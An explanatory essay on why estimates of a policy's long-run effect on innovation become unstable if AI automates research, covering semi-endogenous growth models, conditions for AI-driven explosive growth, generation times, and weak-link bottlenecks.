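# Why the long-run effect of today's choices on innovation cannot be estimated if AI becomes very capable

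## What an innovation counterfactual is and how it is estimated in ordinary times

An innovation counterfactual is the difference over time in technology or income between the world with some change and the world without it. The change may be a policy, a discovery, a delay, or a technology as large as artificial intelligence (AI). Estimating what a research budget buys, for example, requires this comparison. Nobody can observe the world in which the money went elsewhere, so economists simulate both worlds with a model of growth and subtract one path from the other.

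This procedure gives usable answers as long as people do the research and growth stays steady. Strong AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work of human researchers, would end the first condition and might end the second.

The term "innovation counterfactual" is used for two different comparisons, one of which traces the consequences of a small change today. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) compared the status quo with a world in which science stops for a single year. In an interview, *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, he gives a simpler example. If better peer review made science 10% faster, then after ten years the world would be about a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

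The other comparison is between a world with AI and a world that never gets it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, plots simulated income per person with AI as a multiple of its initial trend. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the multiples marked along the path climb from 1.04 to 1.38. If the pace of improvement in computer chips spreads to every task, they climb from 1.5 to 23.5, on a chart that ends around 2060. The world without AI is a trend line that someone has extended by hand, and the gap between that line and the simulated income is the entire effect of AI. For a small change today, by contrast, AI may well arrive whether or not the change is made, and the question is what the change still adds.

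### Technology, and two kinds of effect on it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Some of its growth comes from more workers, and some from more machines, buildings and tools, which economists call capital. Economists attribute the rest to total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, written as A in growth models.

*Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022) uses an example to separate a rise in TFP from the increase in capital that follows it. Suppose someone invents a drug like caffeine that makes everyone slightly better at their jobs. The same people with the same machines now produce more, which is a rise in TFP. But the people who build machines are also better at their jobs, so everyone ends up with more machines, and output rises again. Economists call this second effect capital deepening, and Davidson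 multiplies the gain from TFP by about 1.5 to include it.

A change can affect A in two ways. A *level effect* raises technology by a fixed percentage, after which it grows at the old rate, so technology that is 3% higher in 2100 is still 3% higher in 2200. A *growth effect* permanently changes the growth rate, so the gap widens without limit. For example, raising growth from 2% to 2.1% a year makes income 10% higher after one century and more than 60% higher after five. An economist who mistakes one kind of effect for the other will therefore get the distant future badly wrong, even with a good estimate of the next ten years.

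### The idea production function

Which kind of effect research has depends on how research turns into technology. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from an observation that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize: any number of people can use the same idea at once. Giving a million workers a computer takes a million computers, but somebody needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones. The idea production function puts this in one line:

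growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage by which technology improves in a year. On the right, R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work, and θ (theta) is just a scaling constant that converts this number into a growth rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ = 0.75, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same earlier result. Davidson thinks any value between 0.4 and 1 could be right, but concedes that this range is based mostly on intuition.

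The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues obtained β = 3.1 from US data since 1930 by setting λ to 1. At that value, each doubling of A divides the progress that a fixed number of researchers can make by 2^3.1, or about 8.6, even after accounting for the better tools that come with a higher A.

If β were zero, ideas would not get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers would deliver the same percentage growth forever. Ten per cent more researchers (at λ = 1) would then permanently raise the growth rate by a tenth, which is a growth effect. Jones reads the US record as evidence against this, because research effort has multiplied since the 1930s while TFP growth has held steady or declined. Fort and coauthors, whose firm-level results EIG summarises, however, find that ideas are not getting harder to find. Jones and Davidson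 both take β to be well above zero, in which case a larger research force has only a level effect.

### Why growth can be steady when ideas get harder to find

An economy with β above zero can still grow at a constant rate, provided its research force keeps growing. Growth of A is constant only when the right side of the equation is constant. The term R^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of researchers. The term A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of technology. The two cancel when

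β × growth of A = λ × growth of R,

which gives

growth of A = λ × growth of R ÷ β.

The economy also returns to this growth rate after a disturbance. Growth slows when technology gets ahead of its long-run path, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and it speeds up when technology falls behind. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside it. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so the number of researchers can eventually grow only as fast as the population.

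US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. The blog Conversable Economist relays Jones's list of inventions from that period (electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, the internet) and Jones's remark that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. A model in which each great invention permanently speeds up growth cannot easily explain this, but a semi-endogenous model can, because it assumes that inventions also use up the easier ideas.

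The numbers are also roughly consistent. Davidson cites 4.3% annual growth in the number of US researchers since 1930. Dividing by 3.1 gives TFP growth of about 1.4% a year, and multiplying by 1.5 for capital deepening gives 2.1% annual growth in income per person. This is only a consistency check, because the 3.1 comes from much the same data.

The formula above uses the growth rate of the number of researchers, which for decades has been much higher than population growth. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the world's people doing research, all of which have limits. Clancy, drawing on Jones, notes that once those limits are reached, population growth alone might support growth of only 0.3% a year. In Davidson's main scenario, world population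 levels off at 11 billion around 2100, after which productivity growth gradually falls towards zero.

Even in ordinary times, nobody should be very confident about the path of technology over the next two centuries. But this uncertainty matters surprisingly little for estimating the difference between two paths.

### A worked example: 10% more researchers

Suppose the whole world permanently raises its number of researchers by 10%. Let λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and suppose the number of researchers would otherwise grow by 3.1% a year, so technology would grow by 1% a year. With the change, the number of researchers is 10% higher in every year than it would have been, but it still grows by 3.1% a year.

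In the long run technology must grow at 1% in both worlds, because the formula for steady growth contains the growth rate of researchers and says nothing about their number. Equal growth means that R × A^(−3.1) takes the same value in both. Since R is 1.1 times as large in the world with more researchers, A^3.1 has to be 1.1 times as large as well, and so A is higher by a factor of

1.1^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.031.

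Technology ends up about 3.1% higher and stays 3.1% higher. Solving the equation year by year shows how it gets there:

| Years after the increase | Growth of A with more researchers | Growth of A without | Gap in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.07% | 1.00% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 1.04% | 1.00% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 1.02% | 1.00% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 3.0% |
| Long run | 1.00% | 1.00% | 3.1% |

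At first, 10% more researchers produce 10% more progress. But the ideas they find early can't be found again later, and the remaining ones are harder to find. The boost to growth therefore wears off, though the level of technology stays higher than it would otherwise have been.

The 3.1% estimate changes little under different assumptions. Davidson prefers quite different parameters, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, but they give a long-run gap of 1.1^(0.75/2.4) − 1, or 3.0%. The two results are close because the gap depends only on the ratio of λ to β, which is mainly what past growth reveals. The estimate also doesn't require a good forecast of growth. If the research force grew half as fast, technology would grow at 0.5% a year instead of 1%, and the gap would still approach 3.1%, only more slowly. Most of what an economist doesn't know about the future is the same on both paths, so it cancels when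 one is subtracted from the other.

### Changes that last only a year

The same principles apply to temporary changes, but the estimate depends on what the economist assumes about research afterwards. Davidson's simulation compares two worlds, one of which does slightly more research and development (R&D) for a single year. From the second year on, both have the same number of researchers. The percentage gap between them shrinks towards zero because the extra research uses up ideas that later researchers would have found anyway. In the economy shown in the table, a small gap of this kind halves about every 22 years.

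Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, get a gap that never closes. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist.) They imagine that all innovation stops for one year and that the same projects then resume in the same order. The economy reaches each level of productivity one year late, forever. If a year of innovation normally raises income by g per cent, then income is g per cent lower in every later year. With a discount rate r, which shrinks future benefits to their value today, and innovation spending equal to a share x/y of income, the ratio of benefits to costs is

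(g/r) ÷ (x/y).

They put g at 1.8% and US R&D at 2.7% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, each dollar of R&D returns about 13 dollars. That is an average over all research, good and bad. Policymakers usually have to decide whether to spend an additional dollar, and the return on that dollar could be lower.

The two calculations seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Davidson holds the number of researchers in 2050 fixed regardless of what happened earlier, so a world that has fallen behind has easier ideas left to find and catches up. Jones and Summers delay the whole programme of research by a year, so no catch-up occurs. The effect of an actual pause in funding would probably fall between the two. Both calculations give finite estimates that a funder can use.

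### What "cannot be estimated" can mean

The claim that very capable AI makes innovation counterfactuals impossible to estimate can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest sense of "cannot be estimated" is that the range of answers is too wide to be useful. Different assumptions give estimates so far apart that they support opposite decisions. In Davidson's example, a future technology such as advanced AI greatly speeds up research. If R&D today doesn't affect when that technology arrives, it is worth less than the ordinary estimate, because the faster research would have found the same ideas anyway. If R&D today brings the technology forward, it could be worth more than a hundred times as much. Better evidence could in principle narrow this range.

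A different problem arises when several models fit the available data equally well but disagree about the quantity being estimated. In ordinary times this is common and matters little. For example, λ = 1 with β = 3.1 and λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4 fit the past almost equally well, and they put the effect of the extra researchers at 3.1% and 3.0%. The problem becomes serious when the models give very different estimates for conditions that the data do not cover. More data of the same kind, however precise, would not resolve that disagreement.

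Finally, the effect being estimated may have no finite value. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level of technology, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, sometimes called a singularity. If a policy brings that date forward by a year, then during that year one path has no finite value while the other still does, so the difference between them has no finite value either. More data would not fix this. In the real world, something would have to stop the process before infinity, and the policy's effect would depend on what stopped it, which the equation leaves out.

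### The argument, and who accepts it

The ordinary estimate works because technology does not produce researchers. A higher A makes ideas harder to find but doesn't change the number of people looking for them, so differences between two worlds level off or fade. With strong AI, better technology could mean more and better artificial researchers, who would improve the technology further. Small differences today might then grow, unless some essential tasks stay slow and hold everything else back. We may not be able to tell from records of an economy of human researchers which effect would be stronger, and if we can't, the result of the subtraction described above will be uncertain too.

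Clancy builds a version of this worry into the calculation. The world stays in its present "epistemic regime" as long as past trends remain a useful guide to what a policy will do. Each year there is some chance of leaving that regime through explosive growth, a catastrophe, or a change so large that nobody can tell any more whether the policy helped. Clancy puts that chance at 2% a year: 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for a major economic break of another kind, and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI. An effect 50 years away then counts for about 36% of its full value, and one a century away for 13%. The baseline calculation assumes that the policy makes no difference to welfare after the exit, so everything after that point drops out of the comparison. This keeps the total finite but leaves out the effects that are hardest to estimate.

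The 2% is a judgement, and Clancy also reports much lower figures. Forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk imply a 0.05% to 0.7% chance per year of leaving the present regime, which Clancy thinks is probably too low. At about 0.2% per year, the geometric mean of that range, it would take some 350 years before the chance of having left the regime reached 50%.

People who expect a very fast transition have the most reason to accept the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If so, a twentieth-century trend line would be of little use. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are more guarded. They note that constant growth is a recent anomaly, since growth clearly accelerated with the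 Industrial Revolution. They work out the conditions under which AI would end constant growth, but decline to say how probable those conditions are.

Many economists are more skeptical of rapid AI-driven growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. Conversable Economist expects AI's effect on growth to stay modest for a decade or two. Jones, in the essay that shares its title with the slides, calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to delay the large gains. Clancy doubts that AI would cause explosive growth, partly because physical experiments take time.

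Some of these doubters disagree with the optimists mainly about timing. According to a Princeton summary (2026) of a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years. If that is right, much of the ordinary estimate still applies, because in the example of 10% more researchers, 2.5 of the eventual 3.1 percentage points arrive within 50 years. If strong AI transforms research within ten years, less than one percentage point arrives before the change, and the rest of the estimate assumes conditions that no longer hold.

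## How automated research could make growth speed up

In a semi-endogenous model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. So far the researchers have been people, and a country cannot double its population in a year, though it can buy twice as many computers. If computers could do research as well as people do, the supply of researchers would depend on how much the economy produces and how good its technology is.

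Automated research creates a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for machines, the machines do research that produces ideas, and the ideas raise output, which pays for more machines the next year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call this an economic feedback loop. They distinguish it from a technological feedback loop, which needs no extra output. In that loop, AI researchers write better software, so the same computers can do more research, including research on software and chips.

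A similar loop once ran through human population. When more food meant more surviving children, higher output led to more people and therefore more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer used a model of this kind to explain why population growth sped up over a million years of history. But higher income no longer raises population, so the extra output from a good idea no longer leads to more people who could have new ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, says that labour is probably the only key input that a growing economy can't readily scale up.

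Automated research could restore the feedback loop in which progress adds research effort and that effort produces more progress. Because ideas still get harder to find, growth would speed up only if each round of progress added enough research effort to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next.

### When self-improvement fades and when it takes off

The simplest case has a single technology, AI software. Let S be the amount of research that a fixed stock of computers can do when it runs this software. Suppose for now that a fixed team of people improves the software, that λ = 1, and that the units make the scaling constant equal to one. The idea production function then becomes

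dS/dt = S^(1−β),

where dS/dt is the amount by which S rises per year. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). As with any fixed research team, growth is steady if β is zero and fades if β is above zero. It speeds up only if β is negative, which would mean that each idea made the next one easier to find.

Now suppose the software does the research itself. Doubling S doubles the research that the same computers perform, so the right side gains a factor of S:

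dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β).

The growth rate is now S^(1−β). Progress fades if β is above 1, stays exponential if β equals 1, and becomes hyperbolic if β is below 1. Automation has moved the border from β = 0 to β = 1. Ideas can get harder to find, and growth can still accelerate, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. (With λ below 1, the border is at β = λ, so what counts is whether λ/β exceeds 1.)

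The table shows S for three values of β, each starting from growth of 10% a year:

| Years | β = 2 (fades) | β = 1 (exponential) | β = 0.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

After ten years the paths are still close enough that someone who measured S with a moderate error might have trouble telling them apart. Nine years later, the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

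The mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) brought it into growth economics. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by the four economists who wrote the Davidson paper, describes the 2018 paper's set-up. There too, whether growth fades or reaches a singularity depends on the returns to a machine's existing capability.

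### Automating production and automating research

An economy produces more than software, and most of its work is not research, so Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if machines take over only production, only research, or both.

Automating production has a more dependable effect on growth than automating research. If machines can do every job involved in making goods, including making more machines, the stock of machines can grow exponentially even without new ideas. The growth rate depends mainly on how many machines one machine can build in a year, and it keeps rising if technology improves as well.

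Scarce land and raw materials would slow growth, though perhaps not by much. Capital deepening currently multiplies the growth from technological progress by 1.5, because capital receives about a third of income (1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5). Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources receive 5% of income and machines replace all labor, so capital receives the other 95%. The multiplier is then 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so technological progress of 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year.

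Automating research alone does less. If goods still require human labour, output is roughly proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers. The stock of machines grows in line with output, so when machines do the research, the idea production function becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ.

When research is automated, better technology helps research by increasing the stock of machines, but it also makes ideas harder to find. For the whole economy, λ/β is about 1/3, so the second effect is much stronger. If the population grows at rate n, automating research raises long-run growth from n/3 to n/2. With 1% population growth, this means an increase from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. With a constant population, growth still eventually falls toward zero.

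Growth could be much faster during the transition than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. Research effort could therefore multiply for a while, even if growth later slowed. Growth might never slow, because the extra research would also hasten the arrival of machines that can take over production.

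They also give reasons why λ/β could be higher for machines than for people. A large AI system can share all its information internally, whereas human researchers have to talk and write to each other. A company can also run many copies of its best model, whereas average ability among human researchers has probably fallen as the profession has grown. Correcting for this fall, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate λ/β at about 3/5, still below 1. The ratio looks much higher for AI's own inputs. It is about 5 for computer chips, if other industries contributed nothing to progress in chips, and above 1 for software.

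Other factors could keep automated research from speeding up growth. Automated researchers may need information that only a growing economy generates, in which case even a very large number of them would have to wait for data. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers are available. Companies fund research because they profit from an invention until a better one replaces it, so if automation shortens that period, they have less reason to invest. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

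If machines do much of the work in both production and research, the loop becomes far stronger. Let α be capital's share of income and ξ (xi) the exponent on capital in research, which measures how much research rises when there are more machines. Aghion and colleagues' model gives hyperbolic growth if

ξ / (1 − α) > β.

With fully automated production, α = 1 and the left side is infinite, so even a small role for machines in research is enough to satisfy the inequality. But it can also hold when people still do part of the work in both production and research. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that Trammell found an error in the original proof of this result and supplied a correct one. Jones then obtained a simpler proof from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

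### A condition for the whole economy

That inequality treats all technology as one thing. Davidson and colleagues instead let research on software, on hardware and on everything else feed into each other. Growth becomes hyperbolic (they call it "explosive") when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1.

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do instead of people. The subscripts stand for the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research in the rest of the economy (A). Each β describes how fast ideas get harder to find in its field, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

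Total AI labour depends on how much an economy spends on computers, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. Tracing a 1% rise in AI labour around the loop is one way to understand the formula.

Software research effort then rises by fS per cent, because machines do only a share fS of the work. Software eventually becomes fS/βS per cent better, and hardware fH/βH per cent better, through the same level effect by which 10% more researchers raised technology by about 3.1%. Technology in the rest of the economy improves by fA/βA per cent, which, with capital deepening, raises output by fA/((1−α)βA) per cent. AI labour also raises output directly, by fY per cent.

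Better software, better chips and more money for computers all increase the amount of AI labour, so the four percentages add up. If the total is less than 1%, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before and the process settles down, but if it is more than 1%, each trip adds more.

Davidson and colleagues take βS to be about 1, βH to be 0.2 and βA to be 3.1, with labour receiving two thirds of income. The low value for hardware has a large effect. When chips become twice as good, further progress on chips gets only about 15% harder, far less than the 8.6-fold increase for technology as a whole. With these numbers the condition becomes

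fY + fS + 5 × fH + 0.48 × fA > 1.

The thresholds follow by simple division:

| Where machines take over the same share f of tasks | Left side | Share needed to pass 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 7.48 × f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% gives exactly 1 |
| Research outside software and hardware only | 0.48 × f | Impossible |

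The last row agrees with Trammell and Korinek's result. Even fully automating ordinary research leaves the sum at 0.48, because ideas across the whole economy get harder to find so quickly.

The 13% threshold seems low, mostly because of hardware. If βH were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 20%. The formula also assumes that doing more of the automated tasks can partly make up for doing less of the others. People who stress weak links dispute this assumption, although Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

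Their simulation has machines do all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The sum is then

0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.32,

and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

But if βS is 2 rather than 1, ideas in software get harder to find twice as fast. Machines do the same work as before, but the software term falls from 1 to 0.5 and the sum falls to 0.82, so a singularity never happens. With this pattern of automation, a singularity happens only if βS is below about 1.5, and nobody knows βS well enough to be sure whether it is.

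The estimate is also unreliable when the sum is below 1. When the sum is 0.82, a permanent outside increase of 1% in AI labour eventually grows to 1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + … per cent, or about 5.7%. If βS is 1.6, the sum is 0.95 and the same increase eventually grows to about 20%. So even among economies that never explode, a modest difference in one parameter can more than triple a policy's long-run effect, whereas in the economy of human researchers, quite different parameters gave almost the same answer.

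### Timing and physical limits

The condition determines whether growth becomes hyperbolic but not when. In the software example with β = 0.5, growth that starts at 10% a year reaches infinity in year 20, and growth that starts at 5% reaches it in year 40. If β is 0.95, just inside the hyperbolic range, growth that starts at 10% takes 200 years to reach infinity and would look like ordinary exponential growth for several generations. The six years in the simulation therefore depend on the current speed of AI progress, to which Davidson and colleagues fitted their model, and on how soon machines can do all software research.

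The formula also leaves out the physical limits that would stop real growth. These might take effect soon after the acceleration began or only after technology had improved a millionfold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible limits: silicon chips may reach their best possible design, neural networks may turn out to be a limited kind of algorithm, or the data needed to teach some skills may not exist. An intelligence explosion could also stall well before reaching any of these limits because of flaws in the AI that started it.

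Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also questions what these models measure. Davidson and colleagues use A for the efficiency of AI that already matches human researchers, so a higher A gives an economy more AI labour rather than more intelligent AI. This might understate what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But unlimited labour of today's kind might not help much in fields where the quality of answers can't be tested automatically.

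### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Growth models usually measure research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

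Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, splits AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In the model, progress in software alone can keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed, but only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

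If only efficiency improves, AI becomes ever cheaper to run, but people still have to do the tasks it can't, and those tasks limit research output. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, which makes every task essential. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour can raise research output to only about six times what the same people could produce alone.

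Suppose instead that only capability improves. AI can do more kinds of work, but the computers can still run only a limited number of AI researchers, now spread over more tasks. If there are 100 people and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more, research output can never exceed that of 1,100 people, however versatile the AI becomes. Ideas keep getting harder to find while the research force stays the same size, so growth slows, just as it does with a fixed human population.

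Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns to research. In the notation of the paper, η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Acceleration requires

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

The left inequality is about efficiency, and the right one is about capability. λη/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. It plays the same role as 1/βS in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

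Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). Both rates are in logarithms, so efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. Both estimated returns are above 1, but their 95% intervals extend below 1, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

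Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are a rough summary of noisy published estimates. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

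The model omits factors that could change the result in either direction. It doesn't include better chips or extra spending on computers, so it lacks the loops that contribute 0.32 to the sum in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. It also omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could hold progress back. In the model, AI never becomes able to do every research task, and an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue counts only as a more efficient AI. So the model doesn't describe full automation, which Aghion and colleagues emphasise as the route to explosive growth.

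### The time it takes to go round the loop

In all these models AI improves continuously, as if each discovery helped research immediately. Ord's August 2026 paper examines what changes when improvement comes in steps. An AI system has to design its successor, and somebody has to train and deploy the successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time*.

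With a fixed generation time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many generations can occur before any given date. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level of technology. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the level is finite at every date. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach infinity after one unit of time.

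Reaching infinity requires generations to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In an example Ord cites from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed after four years. The size of each improvement hardly matters, provided the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

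Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. AI could shorten these times. Once they stop falling, growth might settle into a new exponential at a pace set by machines, and later level off near some ceiling.

Growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards a singularity, though economists often treat the two as the same. Trammell and Korinek separate them in an earlier version of their review, following Aghion and colleagues. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output never becomes infinite, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. According to Ord, we should normally expect Type I when a feedback loop speeds up. The difference between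 a world with some policy and a world without it would then be finite at every date, but it could still be enormous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and a one-year delay would lose as much progress as a ten-year delay did before.

Researchers also cannot easily tell from early data which kind of growth they are in. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the models above would suggest a singularity, but one would never occur if the growth rate simply kept rising by 10 percentage points a month. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the rate of improvement changes with the level of technology over the whole future, and measurements cover only a short stretch of that. Ord still counts returns above 1 over such a stretch as some evidence for an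 explosion, and suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

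## How tasks that stay slow could hold growth back

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, a singularity arrives within six years even though people still do 95% of the work outside software research. Economists who emphasize weak links doubt this, because they expect the work people still do to slow everything else down. If they are right, ordinary estimates of a policy's effect will stay useful for decades.

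Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost every other part worked. Computers are another example, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

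### What unlimited software would be worth

Let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the amounts of each task that an economy gets done, and let α₁, α₂ and so on be weights for how much each task matters. Total output is then

Y = (α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula shrinks to

Y = 1 ÷ (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …).

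A road trip works the same way. Each term in the brackets is like the time one leg takes, and output is like the average speed. A driver who could cover one leg instantly would save only the time that leg used to take.

In an economy, a task's share of spending plays the role of the leg's share of the time. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If it became infinitely abundant, its term would fall to zero and the other 98% would remain, so output would rise by a factor of

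(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = 0.98^(−1) ≈ 1.02,

where s is software's share of spending. Infinite software, as Charles Jones tells his audience, would make us just 2% richer.

The table applies the same formula to larger shares and other values of σ. Each entry shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of spending on tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
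| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited supply of half the economy's tasks only doubles output. Raising that share from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as much as the first 90% did, so most of the gain comes only with the last few tasks. The choice of σ changes the result more than 100,000-fold in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top row.

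These are one-time gains. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider the automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by half. If that took a decade, annual growth would be four or five percentage points higher for that decade only. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so people stay idle after machines take over their work. If they moved to the remaining tasks, the gain would be larger. Suppose people do all the work in an economy, and machines then take over half the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. At σ = 0.5, output doubles if the displaced workers stay idle. It quadruples if they move to the remaining tasks, because each of those tasks then has twice as many people. The formula also leaves out any use of the free software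 for research.

Past spending on computers is consistent with a σ below 1. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a larger share of their money on them as prices fell.

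Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may also let harm happen sooner. Charles Jones points out that damage to a single link can disable a whole chain, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great harm long before AI made most people much richer. A policy that speeds up AI might therefore cause harm within a few years but take decades to produce benefits.

### How much past growth came from automation

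Jones and Tonetti first apply the weak-link model to the past. The list of tasks in their model never changes. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. The gain comes after the switch, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people do. There is no gain at the moment of the switch, because the two then cost the same.

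This gives an equation for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at given tasks with any gains that have nothing to do with automation. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Only the 1.2% and the 0.35 come from official statistics. To split the rest, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, multiplying large numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, while walking across a cluttered room is easy for a person but hard for a robot.

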